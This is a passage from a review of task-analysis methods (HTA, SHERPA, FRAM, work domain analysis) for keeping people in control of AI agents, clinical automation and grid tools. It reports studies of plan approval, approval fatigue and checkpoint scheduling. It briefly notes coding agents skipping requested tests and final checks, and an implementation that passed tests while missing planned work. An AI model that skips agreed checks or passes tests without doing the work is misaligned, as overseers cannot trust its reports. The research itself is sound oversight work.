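Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that lets the user intervene at almost every stage. A coordinating program, the Orchestrator, assigns steps to agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. A task runs as follows:

1. The user describes the task, and the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear.
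2. The Orchestrator writes a plan. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it.
3. The user edits the steps, asks for changes or accepts the plan. Execution starts only after the user accepts.
4. The agents carry out the steps. The user can pause them, give new instructions or take over the browser.
5. Before an action that may be irreversible, the system asks for approval.
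6. If the plan stops working, the Orchestrator writes a new one, which the user must also approve.
7. The user checks the final answer, if necessary by going back through the actions under each step.

In Miller's terms, the automation has Approval authority over the plan and risky actions, and Override authority over the rest. Uploading a file always needs approval, while scrolling never does. A language model determines whether approval is needed in doubtful cases, such as clicking a button.

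The plan is simpler than most HTAs because it is always a fixed sequence, with no branch for what to do if, say, a product is out of stock. Mozannar and colleagues accepted this loss of flexibility to keep the plan easy to read and edit. Users can save a plan that worked and run it again, which makes it something like a play, although one successful run is much weaker evidence that it works than a team's practice is.

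### Readable labels, unchecked steps

In Annett's procedure, the people who do the job check the draft hierarchy. An agent's plan usually has one reviewer, who may have delegated the task because it was unfamiliar or tedious. That person can understand every line and still not notice that a step is missing. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about such plans. One described a plan that could not work because of a network restriction, which the agent had overlooked in another team's documentation. Another said some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

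A label can also differ from what the agent does. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people supervised agents on tasks such as planning a trip, and this mismatch was the most frequent error. In one case the activity list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected 9 July.

Even so, plans affect results. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel, Jabbarvand and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to fix software problems. A standard plan improved the agent's success, and periodic reminders of the plan could improve it further, but a poor plan was worse than none. A reviewer who could tell good plans from poor ones would therefore be valuable.

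### An experiment with flawed and correct plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether ordinary users can review and approve an agent's plan step by step. They analysed data from 248 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, and handled six everyday tasks using simulated services. Participants earned an extra £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

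The plans looked like HTAs, with up to three levels numbered 1, 1.1 and 1.1.1. The agent turned each top-level step into exactly one action, as a tutorial explained to the participants. He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups:

| | Agent executes alone | User supervises execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plans alone | 63 people | 64 people |
| User can edit the plan | 61 people | 60 people |

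People editing the plan could add, delete, reword and split steps. Those supervising execution could approve each action, comment on it or replace it with another, but could not go back and change the plan.

He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5 and chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. The last column of this table combines the shares that He and colleagues report for the two groups that could not edit.

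| Task | Quality of the agent's plan | Average quality after editing | Trusted the agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 84% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 94% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 86% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

People trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, about 87% of the time on average. Calibrated trust averaged 0.50, which is what someone would score by trusting all six plans. It was also 0.50 in both groups that could edit, so working on the plans did not make people better at judging them.

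The measure has a weakness, because the question was about the outcome but the scoring depended on the plan. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, so trusting it counted as a mistake, even though the agent working alone got the right result 78% of the time. Trusting the trip plan counted as correct, although the agent working alone got the trip right only 6% of the time. The figure of 0.50 therefore shows that people could not tell flawed plans from correct ones, but it is weaker evidence of how well they predicted results.

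### When the plan was plausible but wrong

The share of correct results varied much more between tasks than between groups.

| Task | Agent alone | User supervises execution | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
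| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan's first step was to log in. Its second was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with the purchase as substep 2.1 and the sale as 2.2. The plan also included a substep to confirm the sale. But because each top-level step became one action, the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

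Someone checking this plan as an HTA might find nothing wrong, since the two suboperations do not overlap and together cover the goal. The problem was how the software interpreted the hierarchy. Miller's team avoided it with a stop rule based on what the software could execute. The participants could have solved it by splitting step 2, but few did. Those who only supervised execution could not add the missing action, and all failed.

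Editing also made good plans worse. The alarm plan was correct, but success fell significantly among people who could edit it. The heading of its first step, "Set the alarm for every day", may have misled some of them, although the substep below it correctly specified Monday to Friday.

For the trip, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervising execution raised success significantly, though more than three-quarters of the supervisors still got a wrong result. Across all tasks, 235 of the 717 executions that started from a top-scoring plan failed. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, so a supervisor who read only the action names would have missed the error.

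He and colleagues expected that involving people in planning and in execution would each improve both calibrated trust and results, but the data supported none of these four hypotheses. Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and people felt less confident about the plans. He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning, but the support is thin because only the trip task showed a significant gain.

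The currency, credit card and repair tasks counted as high-risk because participants in a pilot study had rated them riskier than the other tasks. All three had flawed plans, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality. Participants also could not lose real money.

### Giving the reviewer more to work with

A reviewer who knows how to do the task might help much more. Mozannar and colleagues estimated the benefit by having a language model simulate the user on 162 questions that required web searches, calculations or reading files. Magentic-UI alone answered 30.3% correctly. It answered 51.9% correctly when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, and it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so better planning cannot explain the whole gain.

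Twelve real users then tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Many edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. Five said the plans were wordy or combined several things in one step, as the currency plan did. One user noticed that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway.

Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint to improve the plan itself. The system marks the assumptions behind a coding agent's plan and the evidence for each one, and hides details that only the agent needs. Each phase ends with criteria for completion. Where possible, a criterion specifies a test and its expected result, which gives the step the kind of feedback an operation in HTA should have.

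Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the standard plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without further help.

| Measure | Waypoint | Standard plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review and revise | 18.0 min | 8.2 min |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
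| Willingness to let the agent proceed, rated 1–5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Developers' requests that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

The last row covers requests in the accepted plans that Felder and colleagues could trace in the finished work. In the standard mode, agents neglected seven of these requests, six of which concerned tests, final checks or delivery in small stages. One plan ended with a comparison of the result against every requirement, but the agent never made it, so the check existed only as text, as with the dollar sale. Waypoint's agents did better, but the two sets of requests differed, and the experiment cannot show which part of Waypoint was responsible.

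Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed after using Waypoint, but did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the code. Their extra confidence may have been justified by the clearer criteria, or it may have been the misplaced trust that He and colleagues observed. The software tests do not show which, because every implementation passed them, including 16 that agents produced without a plan. One implementation passed even though it lacked the planned web and mobile changes.

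### Building blocks that run

A developer can tie labels more closely to actions by attaching them to the code that runs. In *MATCH*, Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025) propose a framework in which developers link the functions of an existing AI system to named blocks and join the blocks into a chain. In their loan-approval example, three neural networks each make a prediction, another block combines the predictions, and a further block applies rules the user can edit. The user and a language-model assistant can inspect and control the same blocks.

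These blocks are closer to primitives than the steps of a written plan are. The block that combines predictions, for example, refers to a particular function, whereas an agent can interpret a line of text in several ways. But developers choose which parts of the system to show, so the chain of blocks may be incomplete, and the neural networks remain opaque. Developers also have to build the blocks in advance, while an agent can write a plan for a task that nobody anticipated. Vanbrabant and colleagues present a design, software and a catalogue of blocks, but no user study.

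Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024), in *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, instead use "primitive" to mean a message between a user and a model, such as asking for an explanation or validating a prediction. Designers could use these messages to specify how a person questions or corrects a block.

### What happens as approvals multiply

Longer tasks give errors more chances to occur. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Checking every step is tedious, but an early error that goes unnoticed until the end can spoil everything after it. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated when an agent should stop for a check. In simplified form, the expected time spent on checking and repairing a stretch of n steps is:

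C + Σ P(first error at step m) × [mD + (n − m + 1)R]

C is the time the check takes, D the time to inspect one step when looking for an error, and R the time for the agent to redo one step. The sum runs over every step m at which the first error could occur. Their program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks that minimizes the total time.

In their image-editing task, each of the 12 steps took ten seconds and had a 91% chance of success. If the agent makes an error at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. A check after step 4 would reduce this to 30 seconds. If the error occurs at step 12, the check after step 4 saves no time.

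Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Average time per task fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.5%), and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The calculation assumes that a person who checks will recognise an error, which most participants in He and colleagues' study failed to do in the currency and trip tasks. It also counts only time, so it could treat deleting a file the same as scrolling a page. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. Magentic-UI already has these, but triggers them based on whether an action can be undone. The p × c rule would also account for how likely the agent is to get the action wrong.

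People may stop reading approval requests when there are too many, as they might with stop points in a nuclear procedure. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees said that repeated confirmations had taught them to keep pressing "Enter". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the paper covers only reported problems, these figures can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

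Software that learns from past approvals could make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that treated each approval as evidence of the user's preferences would then ask less often just when the user had stopped paying attention.

Some users supervise an agent by interrupting it rather than approving each action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), measurements by Anthropic suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more. This saves effort, but it depends on users noticing problems without being prompted. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that when people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs,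 they were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. However, they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

A real hierarchy could help with long tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping small actions into larger units, so a user can find the faulty unit and then look inside it. With 64 actions, repeatedly halving the sequence would locate the first error in six checks, while reading from the beginning could take 64. The method works only if the user can tell whether a whole group of actions has succeeded, which again depends on good feedback.

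All of these user studies concern everyday tasks, office work or software development. Mistakes in these settings are often easy to reverse, which is why some of Felder and colleagues' interviewees accepted plans they did not fully understand. A control room operator may be unable to reverse a mistake and may have much less time. But trained operators know their work far better than He and colleagues' participants knew the agent, and might spot a missing step at once. They would compare the plan with how they do the job in practice, which in intensive care can differ considerably from the written procedure.

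## Intensive care: the difference between prescribed work and actual work

Patients in intensive care receive many of their drugs as infusions, which a pump delivers slowly into a vein. The written procedure is simple. A doctor writes a prescription, a nurse collects the drug, a second nurse checks it, and the first nurse starts the pump. Safety researchers call such a description "work as imagined". "Work as done" is how people actually do the task, including the adjustments they make when rules conflict or time is short.

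Dominic Furniss, a human factors consultant, describes one such adjustment in Human Reliability Associates' *AI Agents and Human Performance*. During a project on automation in intensive care, Furniss's team learned that nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving a drug before a doctor had prescribed it. They did this when the patient needed the drug urgently and no doctor was available. Nurses considered it less risky if the drug was not very potent, the patient was already receiving it, or the nurse was experienced.

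To allow for this, the team thought of a system in which a nurse would record the unprescribed drug and the software would immediately ask a doctor to review and authorise it. The nurses said this could not go into the system. They were uncomfortable telling management, because they expected managers to "double down and exclude it". The team knew how people did the work but could not put it into a specification.

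### What software built on the official hierarchy would block

Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) give a fuller account of infusion work in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*. They studied a 20-bed unit in a teaching hospital in the English Midlands, which used paper prescription charts and usually had one nurse per patient. Between September 2018 and May 2019, staff from the unit met roughly once a month with specialists in safety, IT and human factors, and the group walked through the process twice. The staff were part of the research team, and one nurse was more closely involved than any other clinician. The study therefore mainly records how a few people described their work.

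Written as an HTA, the official version of the task might look like this:

- 0\. Patient receives the prescribed infusion
  - 1\. Complete written prescription in place
  - 2\. Drug and equipment collected
  - 3\. Drug, dose and patient checked by a second nurse
  - 4\. Infusion running
  - 5\. Infusion documented and monitored

The plan is 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 > 5. The first two columns of the table come from Furniss and colleagues' findings. The third shows what would happen if AI software controlled the pump and enforced this plan.

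| What staff sometimes do | Why | What the software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Give a drug on a doctor's spoken order | The doctor is busy treating the patient and will write the order later | Refuse to start |
| Continue an infusion whose order is about to run out | No doctor is free to renew it | Refuse to continue |
| Act on an incomplete order, such as "fluids" | The nurse thinks the missing details are unimportant | Refuse until a doctor completes it |
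| Start a low-risk, urgent drug before the second nurse's check | The other nurses are busy | Refuse to start |
| Do a quick check together instead of an independent one | The drug is low-risk and the nurse experienced | Accept it once both nurses sign |

The software would block four practices that staff use to avoid delay, but would not detect the weak check in the last row. Furniss and colleagues warn that a "naïve design" that required a written prescription could be disastrous in urgent cases.

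The researchers did not count how often nurses gave drugs early or compare patients' outcomes, so the study cannot show that the practice is safe. Managers might have good reasons to refuse an exception. A prescription gives the nurse a specific dose and rate to follow, and an exception that is easy to use could spread to cases that are not urgent.

A compromise could follow the design of the unit's pumps, whose drug library has hard limits, which a nurse cannot exceed, and soft limits, which a nurse can override after a warning. Without a prescription, a nurse could override a warning to continue a mild drug but could not start a dangerous one. The overrides would also show how often nurses need this exception, but only if nurses trusted managers enough to record them.

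### Describing variation with FRAM

Furniss and colleagues used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed to describe work as done. FRAM represents a system as a network of functions, the things that people, machines or organisations do. Each function has six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, the preconditions that must hold first, the resources it needs, whatever controls it, and its timing. The output of one function can connect to any aspect of another except its output. "Resonance" occurs when small variations in several functions combine into a large effect.

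The model of the infusion process had 38 functions. A FRAM model covers the possible connections between functions, and an "instantiation" shows the ones that apply in a particular situation. For example, the doctor routinely writes the prescription before the drug is given, but in an emergency a spoken order can start the infusion and the prescription comes later. The nurse must then make sure that the doctor writes the order, a function that is absent from the official hierarchy.

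Some of the variation arises because staff cannot follow every rule at once. Policies require nurses both to stay with their patient and to check infusions for their colleagues. A very sick patient may need 10 to 20 infusions but have too few access points for all of them, and some drugs cannot share a line. Nurses then set priorities, and might run one infusion faster than usual to make room for another, or give a short, non-critical drug first so that it doesn't have to wait for hours. They may use an access point in poor condition if delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

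How thoroughly the second nurse checks depends on how uneasy either nurse feels. A nurse who is unsure about a drug can ask for a fuller check, and a colleague who sees that the nurse is new or stressed can insist on one. The required checks also differ between hospitals. Furniss, Lyons and colleagues observed infusions at 16 English hospital trusts, some of which required only a single check for certain drugs. A task hierarchy that is accurate for one hospital could therefore be wrong for another.

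Furniss and colleagues chose not to classify any variation as good or bad, and they left out ordinary mistakes such as connecting the wrong drug. Their model can show why a nurse skips a check, but a designer also needs to know what happens if the drug is wrong.

### Predicting errors with SHERPA

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, answers that kind of question. David Embrey developed it in the 1980s for the nuclear industry. It begins with an HTA and examines each operation at the bottom of the hierarchy. *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* describes how one group of researchers applied it with seven participants in three focus groups. For each operation, the analyst:

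1. classifies the behaviour, for example as an action, a check, a selection, or retrieving or communicating information;
2. picks the errors that could plausibly occur from a standard list for that type of behaviour;
3. describes the consequence of each error;
4. notes whether a later step would allow someone to recover from it;
5. rates its likelihood and how critical it is as low, medium or high;
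6. proposes a remedy.

*Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, which covers a procedure to open the windpipe, classifies looking for an allergy wristband as a check. A clinician could omit this check, do it at the wrong time or look at the wrong object. The likelihood and criticality ratings serve a similar purpose to p and c in the stop rule, but do not require exact numbers.

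Human Reliability Associates propose extending SHERPA to systems that include AI. The analyst first studies work as done, then names the person or AI system responsible for each step and shows where information or control passes between them. In their example, an operator checks a reading, the operator adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI, these three steps become seven:

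1. The AI monitors the reading.
2. The AI alerts the operator to a deviation.
3. The operator reviews its recommendation.
4. The operator confirms or overrides it.
5. The AI makes the adjustment.
6. The operator monitors the result.
7. The supervisor reviews the log and approves.

People had three steps before and now have four, most of which consist of reviewing or monitoring the AI's work.

### An insulin pump that can hand back control

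In *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019) discuss a future pump that adjusts insulin by itself. If the patient's blood sugar becomes hard to control, the pump has to hand the task back to the nurse. An early alarm may be unnecessary, while a late one leaves the nurse less time to act. The designer must also decide whether the alarm should include the pump's earlier adjustments.

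The following hierarchy is an invented version of the task. Its goal is to keep the patient's blood sugar within a target range.

| Operation | Responsible |
|---|---|
| 1. Other drugs and feeding recorded | Nurse |
| 2. Blood sugar measured | AI pump |
| 3. Insulin rate adjusted | AI pump |
| 4. Control handed to the nurse | AI pump to nurse |
| 5. Insulin rate set by hand | Nurse |
| 6. Control returned to the pump | Nurse to AI pump |

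After operation 1, the pump repeats 2 > 3. If it cannot keep blood sugar in range, the plan continues with 4 > 5, followed by 6 when the patient is stable. The nurse repeats operation 1 whenever the treatment changes. A short SHERPA analysis might include these errors:

| Operation | Possible error | Consequence | Recovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information not communicated: the nurse gives an urgent steroid but does not record it | The pump raises the insulin without allowing for the steroid wearing off, and blood sugar may later fall too low | Nurse notices at an hourly check | Let nurses record a drug before it has a prescription |
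| 3 | Too much: the AI sets too high a rate | Blood sugar falls too low | Separate blood test | Hard limit on the rate |
| 4 | Mistimed: the alarm comes too late | The nurse has little time to act | Nurse notices the trend first | Warn when the rate nears its limit |
| 4 | Incomplete communication: the alarm gives only the latest reading | The nurse repeats an adjustment that has already failed | Nurse looks in the log | Show recent adjustments with the alarm |

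The first error connects this pump to the nurses' unofficial practice of giving drugs before they are prescribed. Rules meant to prevent this practice could make it more dangerous. If the record accepts only prescribed drugs, a nurse who gives one early cannot enter it for the pump to use. Sujan and colleagues warn that such gaps could be catastrophic, because an AI system cannot take account of undocumented treatment.

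Most of the recoveries depend on a nurse noticing something, and people may check less carefully when they rely on automation. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect computer advice reduced the accuracy of doctors who were not heart specialists from 56% to 48% when they read electrocardiograms. In another study, prescribing software reduced errors when it worked properly but increased them by about a third when it missed a problem or gave bad advice. An analyst who writes "nurse notices" in the recovery column should therefore ask whether the nurse would still notice after months of correct automated adjustments.

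Human Reliability Associates add new types of error to cover this, including over-reliance, loss of skill, confusion about what the AI is doing, and workarounds that defeat the AI. Several of these develop over many shifts and do not belong to any one operation. The article does not report a test of the extension, so it is not yet clear whether the longer list helps analysts find more problems.

### Can a careful HTA record actual work?

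A defender of HTA could reply that the official hierarchy for infusions is simply a bad analysis, since Annett's procedure requires the analyst to consult people who do the work. Henderson and Hunter (2018), for example, describe more than ten years of analyses at hazardous industrial sites in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*. They usually draft an HTA from documents and then correct it in a workshop with people who know the task. They often found that recently reviewed procedures still had fundamental problems, because the staff who reviewed them had read them alone and changed only a few details. The discussion led some sites to stop doing the task altogether.

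In *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024) agree that SHERPA and FRAM both aim to represent work as done. They applied both methods to the care of patients whose condition worsens after surgery, in a 54-bed emergency surgery unit. Their HTA had eight subgoals, and its plan depended on a warning score calculated from measurements such as pulse and blood pressure.

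The two methods treated late measurements differently. SHERPA classified them as errors that could delay treatment, with adequate staffing and equipment as the suggested remedies. In the FRAM analysis, staff explained that a nurse might delay a measurement to let a patient sleep or to attend to a sicker one first. Doctors might also ask for more frequent measurements, or act at a lower score, when a patient worried them. SHERPA linked each remedy to a specific risk. The FRAM recommendations, such as better shared workspaces and treatment plans that anticipate complications, were broader and harder for a project team to put into practice.

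The SHERPA analysis drew on four experts, while the FRAM analysis used 31 interviews and 14 workshops, so some of FRAM's richer detail may have come from talking to more people. One researcher, who already knew both methods, carried out both analyses.

Even so, Sujan and colleagues identify limits that more interviews would not remove. An HTA can include a rule for ignoring a high score that is normal for a particular patient, but adding every such exception would make the plan unmanageable. An HTA also cannot easily show how a step under one subgoal affects a step under another. SHERPA treats each step as a success or a failure, although a check can be partly adequate.

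The unprescribed drug shows how quickly a plan can grow. Suppose the plan depends on five yes-or-no conditions: whether the drug is urgent, whether it is potent, whether the patient already receives it, whether a doctor is available, and whether the nurse is experienced. These give 32 combinations. Many would lead to the same action, so an analyst could shorten the plan, but someone would still have to define "experienced" and "potent", which nurses currently judge case by case.

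FRAM records such judgements without turning them into instructions, which makes it hard to use alone as a basis for directing AI. A network of 38 functions is also difficult to read during an emergency. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* notes that FRAM models can become too complex for clinicians who have not used the method before. Sujan, Pickup and de Vos (2022) found in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* that gaps in the guidance could lead people to misuse FRAM. A designer could use FRAM to find where staff need discretion, then mark those points in a simpler hierarchy that the nurse and the software share.

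### Task analysis in recent clinical AI

Developers of clinical AI in 2025 and 2026 have started from tasks in several ways. For *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks*, 16 medical experts divided doctors' work into four phases, from before diagnosis to after treatment. The researchers derived 22 tasks, checked them in a survey of licensed physicians, and built training data and tests for language models around them. This makes a model more likely to be useful for ordinary work, but experts who list typical tasks may leave out exceptions like the nurses' early drugs.

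*Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* starts from observation instead. The researchers wanted to design robots that help with wound care after surgery. They used FRAM to model 28 observed treatments and compared them with descriptions in the literature, because developers often work from textbooks and policies. Observation can reveal habits that staff would not think to mention, though people may avoid breaking rules while someone is watching.

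Other work considers how much authority AI should have over each task. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes dividing clinical work into units and assigning each to one of four tiers according to its risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the result, and how much it depends on a physician's judgement. Physicians would lead the tasks in the most restricted tier, which includes those with time-critical consequences. This keeps AI away from dangerous decisions, but the nurses' problem arose because a decision was urgent and no doctor was available. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* suggests also recording who can start, approve, interrupt, override and escalate each task. The official infusion hierarchy needs this information, although nobody has validated the scheme.

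Clinicians seem to judge AI by how well it fits particular tasks. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of interview studies, found that clinicians liked risk percentages for deciding which patients to see first but often found them confusing when treating an individual patient. *Reconfiguring work*, a paper on radiology, questions whether analysing separate tasks is enough when AI changes a whole profession. Radiologists also consult colleagues and manage uncertainty, work that is hard to separate from reading images.

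The nurses could describe their departures from procedure because they had dealt with similar situations before. But power grid operators may face a combination of faults that nobody has seen, so even a perfect record of past work would not include it.

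## Power grids: unforeseen events and the alternative of analysing the system instead of the task

Operators of a high-voltage grid must keep electricity flowing without letting any line carry more than it safely can. An overloaded line heats up and expands until automatic protection disconnects it. Its power then moves to other lines, which may also overload, and in the worst case the failures spread into a blackout. Engineers use the term "congestion" for an actual or expected overload. Congestion has become more common and harder to predict because wind and solar output changes with the weather.

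Operators also prepare for failures that have not happened. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working if any one component fails. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Together they may carry only 100 MW, because if one fails, the other must take the whole load. At 120 MW the pair is 20% above its N-1 limit, although each line is at only 60% of its capacity. Koster (2025), who observed a control room at the Dutch grid company TenneT, reports in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* that operators there sometimes accept loads above the N-1 limit for a while.

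### Remedies and the last time to choose them

Operators usually respond by switching. Many lines meet at a substation, where they connect to shared conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation electrically and sends power along other routes. Switching costs little and takes effect quickly. Redispatch, in which the grid company pays producers to change their output, takes longer because the operator has to arrange it with outside companies. Operators can also use batteries, reduce consumption slightly or temporarily give up some of the N-1 reserve. Sometimes they wait, because a change in the weather or the electricity price may solve the problem.

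Mussi and colleagues define each remedy's Last Time To Decide as the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. In this invented example, a line will disconnect at 15:00 unless its load falls.

| Remedy | Time needed | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a substation | 10 minutes | 14:50 |
| Have a producer cut its output | 1 hour | 14:00 |
| Start another power station | 3 hours | 12:00 |

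An operator who learns of the problem at 11:30 can choose any of the three options. By 14:20 only switching remains, and if each simulation takes five minutes, there is time to test about six switching options. The plans in an HTA can include such deadlines as conditions, but the p × c stop rule leaves them out. An operation that rarely fails may still need further analysis if it leaves too little time for the operations that follow.

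### GridOptions

TenneT developed GridOptions to find switching plans a day ahead, while operators still have time to compare them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a grid operator's control room. Its first version covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. The method, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, set out, has five steps:

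1. Calculate the load on the lines for every permitted configuration at each time of day, with the grid intact and after each possible single failure.
2. Keep the configurations that stay within limits for long periods.
3. Join them into plans for the whole day. A good plan has low line loadings, few changes and few open couplers. Since these aims conflict, the program tries many random weightings and finds the best plans for each.
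4. Group similar plans and select 20 to 30 that differ in their trade-offs or in the substations they use.
5. Check the selected plans with the more accurate simulator that operators already use.

A table shows the operator how much switching each plan would need and how heavily it would load the grid in each hour. The operator can open a plan to see its details, then chooses one plan or none. People also carry out the switching, so in AI4REALNET's terms this is AI-assisted full human control.

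Viebahn and colleagues, who include the tool's developers, report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. But calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before they could safely use it. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist and calculates only how those plans would perform on the coming day. TenneT revises the list perhaps once a month, after discussing new plans with operators. This makes the plans more like plays, because operators know them before they need them, but the best plan for a particular day may not be on the list.

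Faster algorithms solve only the first problem. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) calculated every optimal plan for one badly congested day on TenneT's grid, within limits on switching and complexity. A plan is optimal if no other plan does better on one of four measures without doing worse on another. Given the line loadings, the program took less than three minutes. It found 163,807,652 optimal plans, but these offered only 83 different trade-offs.

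An operator could reasonably choose among 83 trade-offs. But each one corresponds to about two million plans on average, and those plans may differ in ways the four measures do not cover, such as whether maintenance staff are working near the switches. An operator who picks a trade-off therefore leaves much of the decision to whatever rule selects the plan. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) also reduces the choice to a small set, because operators cannot compare thousands of configurations in real time.

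Operators can direct more in GridOptions than railway dispatchers can in ADA-PMB, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that grid operators cannot yet enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. Such tools are at an early stage elsewhere too. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, found that trials were promising but were confined to test environments or offered only limited support in control rooms.

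### Events outside the hierarchy

GridOptions depends on forecasts, and Groeneveld and colleagues treat forecast production and demand as certain. A task hierarchy has a similar limit. It can include emergency goals and plans with many branches, but somebody has to think of each condition in advance. The main theoretical objection to HTA is that the events that matter most may be ones nobody anticipated, and Roth and colleagues raised this objection about task analysis for nuclear plants.

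The objection is especially strong for power grids. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) describe operators' work as requiring study and adaptation more than repeating prepared scenarios. They expect familiar solutions to stop working in some situations as renewable energy changes how power flows. The stop rule cannot solve this problem, because an analyst cannot estimate p for an event that is not in the analysis.

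### Work domain analysis

Work domain analysis avoids this problem by describing the system instead of the tasks. Its central tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed. It usually has five levels, from the system's purpose to its physical equipment. A much simplified version for a grid might look like this:

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What is the system for? | Reliable electricity at a reasonable cost |
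| Abstract function | What must balance or stay within limits? | Production matches demand, and the grid can survive any single failure |
| Generalised function | What processes achieve this? | Generating, transporting and using power |
| Physical function | What can the equipment do? | A line carries up to 100 MW, and a coupler joins or separates two busbars |
| Physical form | Where is it, and in what condition? | An overhead line cools better than an underground cable |

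Each item is linked to items on the level above, which show why it matters, and to items on the level below, which show how it could be achieved. An HTA also shows why and how, but for actions. The links in a work domain analysis don't depend on what anyone is doing, so they remain valid during an event that has no procedure.

A model of a real grid is much larger. In *Work Domain Analysis of Electric Transmission Networks and Operation*, Hilliard, Brath and Jamieson (2024) recorded 193 concepts that experts at a North American grid operator use, including weather, fuel, power flow and stability. They kept the model manageable by dividing it by concept and by the layout of the network, and published an interactive version. They used it to make technical diagrams more consistent and to design new overview displays. In *Keeping the Lights On Across the Continent*, Tran, Hilliard and Jamieson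 (2017) developed a work domain analysis from interviews, focus groups and observations to determine what information operators need when they monitor a wider area. These uses in design do not in themselves show that operators handle new events better.

### One overload, two analyses

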